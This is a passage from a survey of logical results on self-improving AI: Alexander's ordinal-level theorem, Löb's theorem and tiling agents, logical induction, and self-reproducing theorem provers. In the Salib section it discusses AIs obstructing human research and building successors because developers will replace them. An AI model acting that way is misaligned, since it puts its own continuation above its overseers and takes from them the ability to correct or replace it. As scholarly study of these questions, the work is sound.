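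The corollary allows very long lines of successors. In a descent from ω+5, the first five steps lead to ω. The next step can go to any finite number, and if it goes to a million, a million more steps can follow. Agents that can always add another print command have levels in steps of ω, so for them the same descent starts at ω²+ω·5 and takes five generations to reach ω². It can then drop to ω·n for any finite n. If n is a million, the line can continue for another 999,999 generations before it reaches ω, which would take more than 2,700 years at one generation a day.

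The corollary also doesn't limit how many agents a single parent can build. Alexander imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing better and better subordinates while keeping each of them below its own level. Their levels could be ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, all below a master at ω². He chose ordinals partly to allow for this. On a scale of natural numbers, a series of agents that kept improving would eventually pass any fixed agent, because only finitely many natural numbers lie below any given one.

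The corollary depends on the agents being able to talk about ordinals. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, proves that endless lines exist among truthful theories whose language has no word for ordinal notations. In such a line, each theory includes a correct statement of the next one's code and the claim that the next one is true. He argues that if no such line existed, arithmetic and a definition of arithmetical truth would be enough to define which orderings have no endless descent, which is known to be impossible. He replies in the Knight-Darwin paper that a general intelligence would understand the stronger language. That seems fair, because a machine that is good at mathematics could learn the one rule the corollary's proof needs.

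*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves a similar result about formal theories. It concerns statements of the form "for every set of numbers X, ...", where the rest refers only to numbers and X. One example is the claim that an ordering has no endless descent. The paper shows that there is no endless sequence of theories in which every theory is correct about all such statements and proves that the next one is too. The short proof in *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) is by contradiction. A theory asserting that such a sequence exists could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory of this strength can do that.

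However, Pakhomov and Walsh note that there are endless sequences of sound theories in which each proves only that the next is consistent. The known examples are artificial, but they show that the limit comes from requiring the parent to prove that its successor's theorems are true. A parent that required only consistency could belong to an endless line, but it would have less reason to trust its successor, since a consistent theory can still prove something false, such as that a program eventually stops when it actually runs forever.

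### What the parent has to know

The theorem applies only to idealised agents, which know everything that follows from what they know, and some of its assumptions about them matter more than others. In a thought experiment, Alexander orders every agent to do nothing but state the facts it knows in a certain mathematical language, then cuts off its senses. He grants that a real agent might state A, and state that A implies B, but never state B because its memory is limited.

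The parent's reasoning takes little time, because pasting code into a simulator is quick and the parent never has to run P. Alexander therefore rejects the objection that a successor may take too much computation to simulate. The comparison between agents does assume unlimited time, because an agent's level depends on everything it would ever list. A successor could therefore list more notations than its parent in any given century and still have the lower level. Alexander accepts that a faster successor may be better at solving problems, but he thinks the knowledge in a line of successors "must degenerate" without outside help. He compares such a line to the hydra in a mathematical game of Kirby and Paris, which seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies in the end.

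It is much more demanding to assume that the parent is certain its successor is truthful. Alexander argues that a parent which wants an intelligent successor should design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. This is sensible, but the parent may not know whether it has succeeded. It could test the successor on ten thousand programs, find no mistakes and still be unable to rule one out on the next program. If it trusted the successor anyway and the successor was wrong, P would not be a notation, and the parent would believe something false. Alexander notes this danger. The theorem does not cover parents that rely on tests, as Deep Blue's designers did.

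Ashby's method of random variation and selection escapes the theorem because its designer tries out settings it cannot vouch for and keeps whatever passes. Not knowing which design will result would not be enough on its own, because Alexander extends the proof to a parent that picks its successor at random from a finite list of designs and knows that the result will be truthful. Such a parent must know that every design on the list is truthful, so each of them ranks below it.

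In this theorem, a parent fully knows its successor's code if it has the code and can reason about it as text, even if it doesn't understand how the design works. A parent that has trained an enormous neural network can load the network's file into its simulator like any other program. The difficulty of understanding the network matters only because it makes truthfulness harder to establish.

### Two parents with secrets

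A parent that lacks part of the successor's code cannot write P. Alexander therefore describes two agents that each write part of a successor and hide it from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the successor, even though neither has its complete code. The theorem then no longer implies that the successor ranks below them, but it does not guarantee that the successor ranks above them either.

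Even with this escape, the successor must rank below any single ancestor that built both parents without help and could infer the successor's code and truthfulness from the parents'. Two machines from the same closed lineage therefore cannot rise in rank indefinitely by withholding information from each other.

In this argument, the successor can outrank both parents only while each keeps its half of the program secret from the other. If one parent shows its half to the other, the parent that reads it has the complete code of a successor it already trusts, so its level rises above the successor's. It rises because the parent has received information it could not have derived, not because it has become cleverer. Collaboration works here because each parent is an outside source of information for the other.

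Alexander suggests that his result favours research on groups of cooperating agents. He also suggests that people who worry about losing control of AI might create only one such machine, since the theorem would constrain its reproduction. This would be a weak safeguard, because a lone machine could still have a very long line of descendants, each faster than the last.

### Does an ordinal measure intelligence?

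Alexander defends his measure by arguing that naming ever larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise. Any agent that can use a technique can also repeat it, so naming a substantially larger ordinal requires a new idea. He also wants a scale that no agent can climb without limit. Many agents can climb without limit on an earlier scale by Bill Hibbard, which uses natural numbers, but no machine can do so on the ordinals that programs can notate.

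Proof theorists already use ordinals to measure the strength of theories. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) supports the practice by showing that, for most theories, the traditional ordinal equals a rank based on which other theories each one can prove sound. This makes Alexander's levels a plausible measure of proof strength, but not of intelligence in general.

Even within mathematics, a high level may be a poor measure of ingenuity. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts ε₀ as an ordinal because a trusted maths professor said so. This puts it above an agent that worked out ω² by itself and got no further. A programmer could also give a very simple machine a high level by adding one true statement about a notation for a large ordinal to its list of facts.

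Alexander does not claim that his measure of intelligence is the only correct one. He compares his levels to IQ scores, which also put people in a single order even though one person may be better than another at some things and worse at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume such an order too, because exponential growth requires a scale. Alexander also concedes that an agent could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and he suggests "mathematical-knowledge-level" as a possibly better name. The corollary still holds, because it refers only to code and truthfulness. But a reader who rejects the measure can conclude from it only that the line of successors must stop somewhere, not that each successor is less intelligent than its parent.

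He has since continued to look for suitable scales, mostly for agents that act or make predictions. Alexander (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, surveys variations on Hibbard's measure based on different ways of comparing how fast functions grow. Alexander and Pedersen (2024) found that one version of a well-known measure, which scores agents by the rewards they earn across many environments, gives certain agents a score of 0 even though some of them outperform others. The problem disappears if scores can include infinitely small quantities. These papers strengthen his case that ordinary numbers are too coarse for some comparisons, but they don't show that ordinals rank parents and successors in the way that matters for self-improvement.

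### Successors that keep learning

Even if a parent knows everything about its successor when it builds it, the successor can later learn things the parent doesn't know. Alexander argued in 2019 that at any moment the successor has made only finitely many observations, so the experimenter can tell the parent exactly what they were before comparing the two. Once told, the parent outranks the successor as before.

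This answer implies that observation can add something, since the parent wouldn't need to be told about the successor's observations if it could have derived them. The theorem now compares the successor with a parent that has received new information, but the original question was whether the successor could surpass the parent that built it. If the parent turned itself into the successor, there is no separate parent left to inform.

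Suppose a parent at level ω·10 builds a successor at ω·9. The successor reads a reliable book that contains a notation for ω·19, and its level rises to ω·20, well above its parent, which has not read the book. Telling the parent about the book would restore the parent's lead only if the parent also knew that the successor was still truthful after reading it. That is harder to know than whether the original design was truthful, because a successor that learns from books can also learn their mistakes.

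The successor can then build a machine at ω·19, which may find a better book and rise further. Such a line could go on forever, with each creation lowering the level and each period of learning raising it by more. This would not violate the corollary, because each parent vouches for its child as it was before learning anything, and the child knows more by the time it becomes a parent.

Most of what a machine learns from the world has nothing to do with ordinals and does not change its level on Alexander's measure. For example, a successor that explored a city and memorised the streets would stay at the same level.

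## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Alexander's theorem assumes that the parent already knows its successor is truthful, and doesn't explain how the parent could find this out. If the parent accepts only what it can prove, a result in logic called Löb's theorem makes this difficult, even when the successor reasons from the same axioms as the parent.

### The theorem and its proof

Let T be a formal theory that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode proofs, so "T proves φ" is itself a statement of arithmetic, written □φ. The arrow → means "if ..., then ...". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

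Anyone who trusts T will accept, for example, that if T proves Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), then the conjecture is true. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove this conditional only if it also proves the conjecture. The theorem concerns trust in advance, when nobody knows yet whether a proof exists, and casts no doubt on proofs already found.

The argument uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Gödel's methods give such a sentence for any φ. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of the following lines.

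1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because T can combine its proof of line 1 with any proof of L.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), because whoever can prove an implication and its first half can prove its second half.
4. □L → □□L, because T can verify any proof of L.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
7. L, because L is equivalent to line 6.
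8. □L, because lines 1 to 7 amount to a proof of L.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

If φ is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a theory proves that it will never prove "0 = 1", then it also proves "0 = 1".

### Approving an identical successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling agents", which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They wanted the approval to rest on something like proof because small risks add up over many modifications. If each modification has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that at least one in a thousand will ruin them is 63 per cent. According to the paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, statistical tests are therefore unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic.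 A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true.

Suppose that parent and successor both run a chemical plant with a thousand valves, and that each opens a valve only after proving in T that this is safe. The successor is faster but otherwise identical. The parent can read its code and prove the following:

If the successor opens a valve, then T proves that opening it is safe.

Before building the successor, however, the parent needs to prove something slightly different:

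If the successor opens a valve, then opening it is safe.

To get from the first statement to the second, the parent has to prove for every valve that if T proves it safe to open, it is safe to open. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication for valve 417 only if T proves that valve 417 is safe to open. A theory that proved the implication for all thousand valves would therefore prove all of them safe to open, including any that would flood the plant. So the parent cannot approve the successor, even though both use the same axioms.

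The parent could instead check all the valves itself and build a successor that opens only the ones the parent has cleared. But then the parent would have to know the successor's conclusions in advance, as premise 2 of the original objection claims, and would gain little from the successor's speed. The more abstract approval that Fallenstein and Soares proposed in 2015 would avoid this, but Löb's theorem blocks the parent from inferring "this is safe" from "the successor has established that this is safe".

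The obstacle also applies to an agent's trust in itself. Nik Weaver observes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that an agent considering a change to itself cannot affirm that even its current reasoning is sound. An agent that required this affirmation before approving a successor would have trouble justifying its own continued operation.

### Losing strength with each generation

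A parent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T together with the principle that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem permits this, because the principle is about T, not T+1. Adding the same principle about T+1 gives T+2, and so on. A parent that uses T+3 can approve a successor that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The agent that uses T cannot approve another successor in this way.

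Starting with a stronger theory delays the end of the line of successors but does not prevent it. A parent could use T+ω, which combines all the theories T+n, but its successor would have to use T+n for some particular finite n. Larger ordinals give the same result, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The line also ends under Alexander's theorem, but here it ends because agents cannot prove their own theories sound.

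Kirby and Paris's hydra game shows what an agent loses when each successor reasons in a weaker theory than the last. The hydra is a tree with a body at the bottom and heads at the tips, and the player cuts off one head per turn. If the head was attached directly to the body, nothing grows back. Otherwise, the hydra grows copies of what remains of the branch that carried the head. These copies sprout one joint below where the head was attached, one copy on the first turn, two on the second, and so on.

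Suppose a hydra has one neck with two heads at its end. The player cuts off one head, and a copy of the damaged neck appears beside it, leaving two necks with one head each. Cutting off a second head leaves a stump, which counts as a head, and adds two copies of the stump. Cutting off the last of the upper heads leaves another stump and adds three copies. Seven heads now grow straight from the body, and the player needs seven more turns to remove them, making ten in all. Taller hydras can last vastly longer, but the player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts.

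PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 can prove it for all heights, because PA proves that it has a proof for each height, and PA+1 adds that whatever PA proves is true. A program could let the user choose a hydra of any height and then play until the hydra is dead. A parent using PA+1 can prove that this program always finishes. Its successor, using PA, cannot, so if it acts only on proof, it will have to refuse tasks that its parent would have accepted.

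### Rules that approve too much

One attempt to avoid this problem loosens the rule for approval so much that it accepts every action. Under the looser rule, an action is acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable under this same rule. Although it seems that a chain of such proofs would have to end in a proof of safety, it does not. For any action, T can prove that if T proves the action acceptable, then it is acceptable, because this follows from the definition. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves the action acceptable, whether or not it is safe.

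A parent could also assume that its own theory T is consistent, and approve an action if T proves "if T is consistent, this action is safe". But this is the same as using a slightly stronger theory, T plus the statement that T is consistent. A successor with the same rule would use the stronger theory too, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory just as it applied to T.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) uses a toy model to examine approval that depends on the parent's own success. A program has to answer one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. A program is a winner if it and every program in every line of successors starting from it say yes to chocolate. Each program can find out whether PA proves a given statement. A program that accepts only successors that PA proves to be winners is itself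 a winner, but it rejects a copy of itself.

Suppose program X instead accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts its own copy, but it also accepts every other program. If X accepts Y, then X can be a winner only if Y is one too. PA can formalize this reasoning, so PA proves that if PA proves the conditional, then the conditional is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional, and X accepts Y even if Y always refuses chocolate.

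Counting steps solves the problem in this model. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X now accepts Y only if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. Since X always accepts chocolate, it cannot lose in one step, and neither can any successor it accepts, provided PA is sound. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, so its successors cannot either, and the same argument covers every larger number of steps. X also accepts its own copy. This avoids the earlier collapse because accepting Y guarantees only that Y survives one step fewer than X does.

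A reader named Wei proposed another rule, under which Y must say yes to chocolate and accept only programs that X would accept. This rule looks less promising for self-improvement, because the range of acceptable successors can shrink from one generation to the next but never grow.

### Endless lines that keep their strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for a line of proof-based agents to continue forever. In both, as Weaver describes them, each agent can prove that activating the next one is justified, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

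The first construction uses an infinite series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂, .... The simplest version adds to each theory the principle that whatever the next one proves is true, but this makes the theories inconsistent. Adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove that this always works. Since T₀ also includes the principle that whatever T₁ proves is true, it proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

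Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by adding a condition about ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory), the usual foundation of mathematics. Each theory Tₙ now includes the weaker principle that if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. For any particular n, a calculation settles whether the condition holds. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the condition always holds, so an agent using any theory in the series can rely on the next one. But none of these agents can prove that the condition holds for every n, which would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, so adding 1 to every index no longer works.

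The drawback is that an agent using T₀ would falsely believe that standard mathematics is inconsistent. T₀ proves that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n, and so it proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. The agent could never find such a number.

Such an agent could also fail at simple tasks. Suppose that some agent in the line has to press a button, and that each agent does nothing if it can prove that a later one will press it. The first agent knows that the second will either press the button or prove in T₁ that a later agent will. The first agent accepts whatever T₁ proves, so it concludes that a later agent will press the button and does nothing. Every agent in the line reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

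In the second construction, parametric polymorphism, all the agents use a single theory with an extra symbol k, which stands for a whole number that the theory leaves almost entirely unspecified. The new principle is that if k is greater than 0 and the theory proves some statement about k, then the statement is true of k − 1. For example, if the successor proves that an action is safe for the next k steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. That is enough for a parent that wants safety over k steps in total, because building the successor takes one step.

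This theory is consistent. If k is 0, the new principle has no effect, and if the theory holds when k is some number n, it also holds when k is n + 1. Its theorems are therefore true however large k is, and someone outside the system can conclude that the line of successors is safe for any number of steps. The agents themselves cannot conclude this without adding the condition that k is greater than 0, and it is hard to say what k would mean to them or why they should believe in it. But this theory does not force them to believe anything false about ZF.

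Weaver suggests instead limiting what the successor can do. If the successor may only think, while the parent controls all actions, the problem reduces to the easier one of trusting particular judgements. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean making part of its code off limits, so that it could improve how it looks for proofs but not how it decides to act on them.

Neither of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions lets a parent approve a successor with greater proof strength. Both allow faster successors, because the parent's argument doesn't depend on how quickly the successor finds its proofs. If capability means performance within a budget, greater speed is enough for a line of agents to keep improving.

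### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem is only about proof, and few real decisions rest on proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can treat its own future judgement as strong evidence without treating it as a guarantee.

The best-known model of this is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The traditional test of rational belief is that no bookmaker can offer a set of bets on which the believer is certain to lose money. This test is too strict for mathematics because it assumes that people see all the logical consequences of what they know. A logical inductor only has to avoid losses that a bookmaker could find without too much computation.

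Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its later self. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance that some remote digit of π is 7. On the assumption that its later self will put the chance above 90 per cent, it puts the chance at about 90 per cent or higher. The guarantee uses slightly blurred thresholds, which make it approximate but keep statements about the reasoner's own probabilities from breaking it. It also applies only in the long run, and the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything.

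The later self has had more time to think, so the result covers a successor with better performance. It does not cover one with greater stored capacity, because the present reasoner would reach the same beliefs if it ran long enough. The result also does not apply to a successor with a different design.

### A tiling theorem for agents that weigh outcomes

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport took up the tiling problem again in 2025, for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that version. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they learned what situation they were in.

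In their simplest result, an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. A robot could change its circuits with a soldering iron, or it could pretend to and then behave as the modified robot would have, with the same result. Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying, because the robot makes all its decisions at once and has no later decision-maker to trust.

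In their main theorem, the agent decides separately in each situation. For example, it might be able to rewire itself on Monday so that it will sell its shares on Tuesday. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then selling on Tuesday anyway, which is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday action and a Tuesday action. The agent expects its Tuesday choice to be as good as the Tuesday half of that combination, so it can do at least as well on Monday without rewiring itself.

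The theorem has five assumptions. First, each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger further modifications. Second, a modification has the same expected value as acting the same way without it. Third, the Monday and Tuesday decisions do not work against each other. Fourth, the agent knows what rule it follows, though not which action the rule will select. Fifth, the agent expects its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best option, without knowing which option that is. Demski and his co-authors compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the principle that a parent should not have to predict its successor.

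That assumption also removes the usual reason for self-improvement. A faster processor can help a chess program because the program's next move may not be the best one available. An agent that already expects to choose as well as possible tomorrow has no reason to replace itself with a better version. The modifications in this model also only fix particular actions in advance and cannot make the agent think faster or better. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent will not modify itself, which is useful for preserving safeguards, but it does not show that a parent could approve a stronger successor.

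A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the demand for perfect foresight. If the agent underestimates its future choice by some amount, a modification can look better than it should by at most that amount. With repeated learning, the average error shrinks towards zero. These results require either that certain probabilities are independent or that certain actions are best whatever else the agent does. Another option is to require the agent to explore.

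A shrinking average still allows serious mistakes. An agent that erred badly on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make a thousand bad errors in its first million rounds, or one per thousand rounds, and that rate would keep falling. This guarantee is weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, because a single error could be catastrophic. The follow-up is also about whether an agent wants to modify itself, so it adds nothing to the original theorem on stronger successors. In *coherent care*, Demski writes that he has many ideas for his next tiling theorem but has found it hard to settle on an achievable step.

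### Christiano's case against a separate problem

Paul Christiano, who helped refine the tiling paper at a MIRI workshop in 2012, doubts that stable self-improvement needs special treatment. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. When it considers building a successor, it estimates the value of a world containing that successor, as it would estimate anything else. If it is good at estimating, it will get this about right and won't predictably trust the successor too much or too little. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can leave it to such an AI once it exists.

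He also thinks that people trust themselves because they have seen how often they turn out to be right, not because of an axiom. An agent should treat its own judgements like the views of wise peers, as evidence that further considerations can overturn. Such an agent does not need to prove that every conclusion its successor reaches will be true, so the parent's difficulty with the thousand valves does not arise.

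*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues that small risks accumulate over many modifications. Christiano replies that an AI may not need many. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by more than 13, by which point the AI can redesign itself so much better that the earlier work is obsolete. If each change carries an independent risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is about 1 per cent for ten changes and 63 per cent for a thousand. He adds that older versions can monitor newer ones, and that few bugs would change a program's goals while leaving its behaviour almost normal.

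The number of changes matters less if each one is riskier. At 5 per cent per change, ten changes carry a 40 per cent risk. So the dispute depends mainly on how well a parent can detect a successor whose goals have shifted. Christiano's argument assumes that the parent can estimate this well. Human estimates may be poor when the successor is much more capable than anyone judging it, and an AI that estimates only as well as humans would have the same problem. Christiano grants that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy.

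Another worry is that an AI that wrongly rejects some valid form of argument might design successors that reject it too. Christiano expects an AI that cares about accurate predictions to adopt any form of argument that reliably produces them. This seems plausible for arguments whose conclusions the AI can check, but less so for a principle such as "whatever this theory proves is true", since no finite number of checks could confirm it.

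The announcement also defends the research by arguing that a person who cannot say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power does not understand the game well enough to build Deep Blue. Likewise, someone who cannot solve the simplified problem about proofs is unlikely to understand the realistic one. A commenter objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them would probably be wasted. The reply was that even an unrealistic model lets researchers state precisely what it fails to do. That is a good reason to study the Löb problem, but it does not show that real agents will run into it.

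### Salib on why an AI might refuse

Salib warns that a misaligned successor would endanger its parent, and his argument does not depend on formal proof. He first posted it in 2023, and Lawfare published it in 2024. Christiano uses the example of a successor with the right goals, while Salib asks how the parent could make sure that its successor has them.

An AI that gives its successor a copy of its own goal may still end up competing with it. In Salib's example, an AI gets credit for the paper clips it makes, and it builds a better AI with the same goal. The new AI gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel. The parent could instead give both a single shared score. However, training often instils goals the trainer didn't intend. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. In a new environment with twice as many keys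 as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. A parent AI would face the same problem when it trained a successor. It might not even know its own goals well enough to copy them, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

Salib expects most AIs to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can align the result. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. His evidence about machines came from GPT-4, which could explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Even if the abilities arrive in that order, progress might not pause, since people also understand the danger and still build more capable systems. Salib attributes this partly to competition, and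 thinks AIs might find it easier to cooperate because there would be fewer of them and they could show each other their code.

He also notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it could equally push an AI towards taking the risk of building a successor. If its developers are going to replace it next year anyway, it may prefer a successor that probably shares its goals to one it had no part in designing.

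The danger also depends on the kind of improvement. Salib considers faster hardware fairly low-risk because the AI would not need to retrain itself, though he warns that running much faster might still change its priorities. A cautious AI could therefore decline to build a successor that learns new goals but still agree to run its existing code on a better chip.

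## Machines whose offspring prove more than they do

Löb's theorem makes it hard for a parent to prove that its successor is trustworthy, but the parent can still build a successor with stronger axioms and skip the proof. A parent that does this ignores premise 1 of the original objection, that a parent must first judge its successor reliably. Its descendants can then prove things that the parent could never prove.

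### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann considered this question in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949 and noticed that two plausible arguments lead to opposite conclusions. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and instructions for building it, so complexity should fall with each generation. But living things descend from much simpler ancestors, so complexity can also rise.

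Von Neumann concluded that there must be a threshold. Machines below it can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts.

He supported this with a design for a machine that reproduces itself from a supply of loose parts. It has three units. The constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description. The copier makes two copies of any description. The controller runs the copier, then runs the constructor on one copy and attaches the other to the new machine. Given a description of these three units, the machine builds another like itself, with the description attached. The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy, so the description does not have to contain a description of itself.

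The same machine can build something more complex than itself. If the description also covers a device that the parent lacks, such as a calculator, the parent builds a copy of itself with that device, and the offspring can pass it on. If a random error changes the calculator's part of the description, later generations inherit the change. An error in the rest of the description usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

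The offspring has more parts than its parent, but the parent already contained the description of the calculator. Whether this counts as a gain in complexity depends on how complexity is defined, and von Neumann admitted that he had no good definition. He was thinking of the difficulty of a machine's tasks, but he expected that even counting parts would show a threshold.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures a similar threshold for self-improvement: only a system that can examine itself can keep improving without human help. If examining itself just means having access to its own code, the threshold is low, because a program can refer to its own text while doing other work. This follows from the recursion theorem, a standard result that Fenner explains in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (2024).

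Von Neumann also thought that describing what a complicated machine can do is harder than building it. When Arthur Burks, who edited his unfinished work, asked Gödel what this might mean, Gödel suggested the example of a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine. Its design is finite, but no procedure predicts everything it will do, so a complete account of its behaviour would have to list every case. This example is hard to reconcile with Gödel's remark that a creator must know every property of his creatures, unless knowing a design counts as knowing all its consequences.

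### Myhill's line of theorem provers

In "The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction" (1964, reprinted in Burks's *Essays on Cellular Automata*, 1970), the logician John Myhill defined "more capable" by the theorems a machine proves. He showed that some machine could build a successor that proves everything its parent proves and more, and that this successor could build a still stronger one, and so on without end. The result applies to idealised machines with unlimited time, and it does not require any parent to verify that its successor's theorems are true.

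The simplest example starts with a theory T₀, such as PA. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent", T₂ is T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on. Machine 0 lists the theorems of T₀, Machine 1 those of T₁, and the machines differ only in this number. Each follows two instructions:

1. Print a copy of this program with the number increased by 1.
2. List the theorems of the theory with the current number.

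The first instruction takes one line of code and gives the machine a stronger successor. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains that each theory in the series is strictly stronger than the one before it because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T₀ is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so T₁ adds an axiom that T₀ cannot prove.

For example, a program that searches the theorems of T₀ and stops if it finds "0 = 1" will run forever if T₀ is consistent. Machine 0 can never prove that it will, but Machine 1 can prove it almost at once, so Machine 1 is stronger and not just faster. The gain is modest, because such consistency axioms never prove that the player always wins the hydra game. Proving that takes a stronger axiom, such as the principle that whatever PA proves is true.

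Machine 0 cannot prove that T₁ is consistent. If it could, it could also prove that T₀ is consistent, since any contradiction in T₀ is also in T₁. T₀ would then be inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Machine 0 has its successor's code but cannot prove that the successor is truthful, so Alexander's theorem does not apply and the successor can be stronger.

The successor can also be useless. Suppose T₀ is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, T₀ is consistent too, because PA cannot refute the extra axiom. But T₀ contains PA, so it also proves that T₀ is inconsistent. T₁ adds the axiom that T₀ is consistent, which contradicts this, so Machine 1 will prove every statement, true or false. To avoid this, T₀ must never prove that a program eventually stops when it actually runs forever. This condition is stronger than consistency, so Machine 0 cannot prove that T₀ meets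 it.

Running the successor for a while would not rule out a contradiction, because one might appear later. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) makes a similar point about self-reproducing patterns on a grid of cells. A finite run can confirm that a pattern has made a thousand copies, but only a proof can show that it will make any number of copies. The paper therefore proposes measuring self-reproduction by the length of the proof that the pattern works.

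### Going past the finite stages

The series can continue past the finite numbers. A designer can combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into a single theory T_ω, then add "T_ω is consistent" to get T_ω+1. Turing studied such series in his doctoral thesis, and they are now called Turing progressions, as in *The logic of Turing progressions* (2016).

Past the finite stages, the machine needs a notation for the ordinal it has reached. A theory with infinitely many axioms needs a program to list them, and many programs can stand for the same ordinal. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) stresses that each theory in the series belongs to a notation, not to the ordinal. Two notations for ω+1 can lead to theories that prove different theorems.

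Turing showed that the choice of notation can even settle an open problem. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. Program W checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on. For each one that is the sum of two primes, it prints the notation for the next finite number, starting with 0. If it ever finds an exception, it instead prints program V, which does nothing but print W. The recursion theorem allows W and V to refer to each other. Since there are no exceptions, W stands for ω and V for ω+1.

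Let T_W combine the theories for all the notations W prints, and let T_V be T_W plus "T_W is consistent". T_V can then prove Goldbach's conjecture:

1. If the conjecture is false, W eventually prints V, so T_W includes everything in T_V.
2. T_W then proves that T_W is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.
3. T_V has the axiom that T_W is consistent, so the conjecture must be true.

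The same method works for any true claim that every whole number passes some test a computer can carry out. But Turing said his theorem was "of no value" for deciding whether such claims are true. Anyone who wants to rely on T_V must first know that W is a notation, which requires knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture were false, W would not be a notation, and T_V would be inconsistent. A parent that picked W by luck would have a successor that proves the conjecture, but it would have no more reason to trust that successor than one based on a similar program for a false conjecture.

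Solomon Feferman replaced consistency with a stronger principle called uniform reflection, which states, for each property, that if the theory proves a number has the property, then the number does have it. He proved in 1962 that adding this principle repeatedly, along suitable notations, makes every truth of arithmetic provable. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) gives ω^(ω^(ω+1)) as his construction's upper bound on the number of steps. It also notes that Feferman's original proof, like Turing's, uses non-standard definitions of the axioms. The definition of T_W in the example above is non-standard because it includes a search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture.

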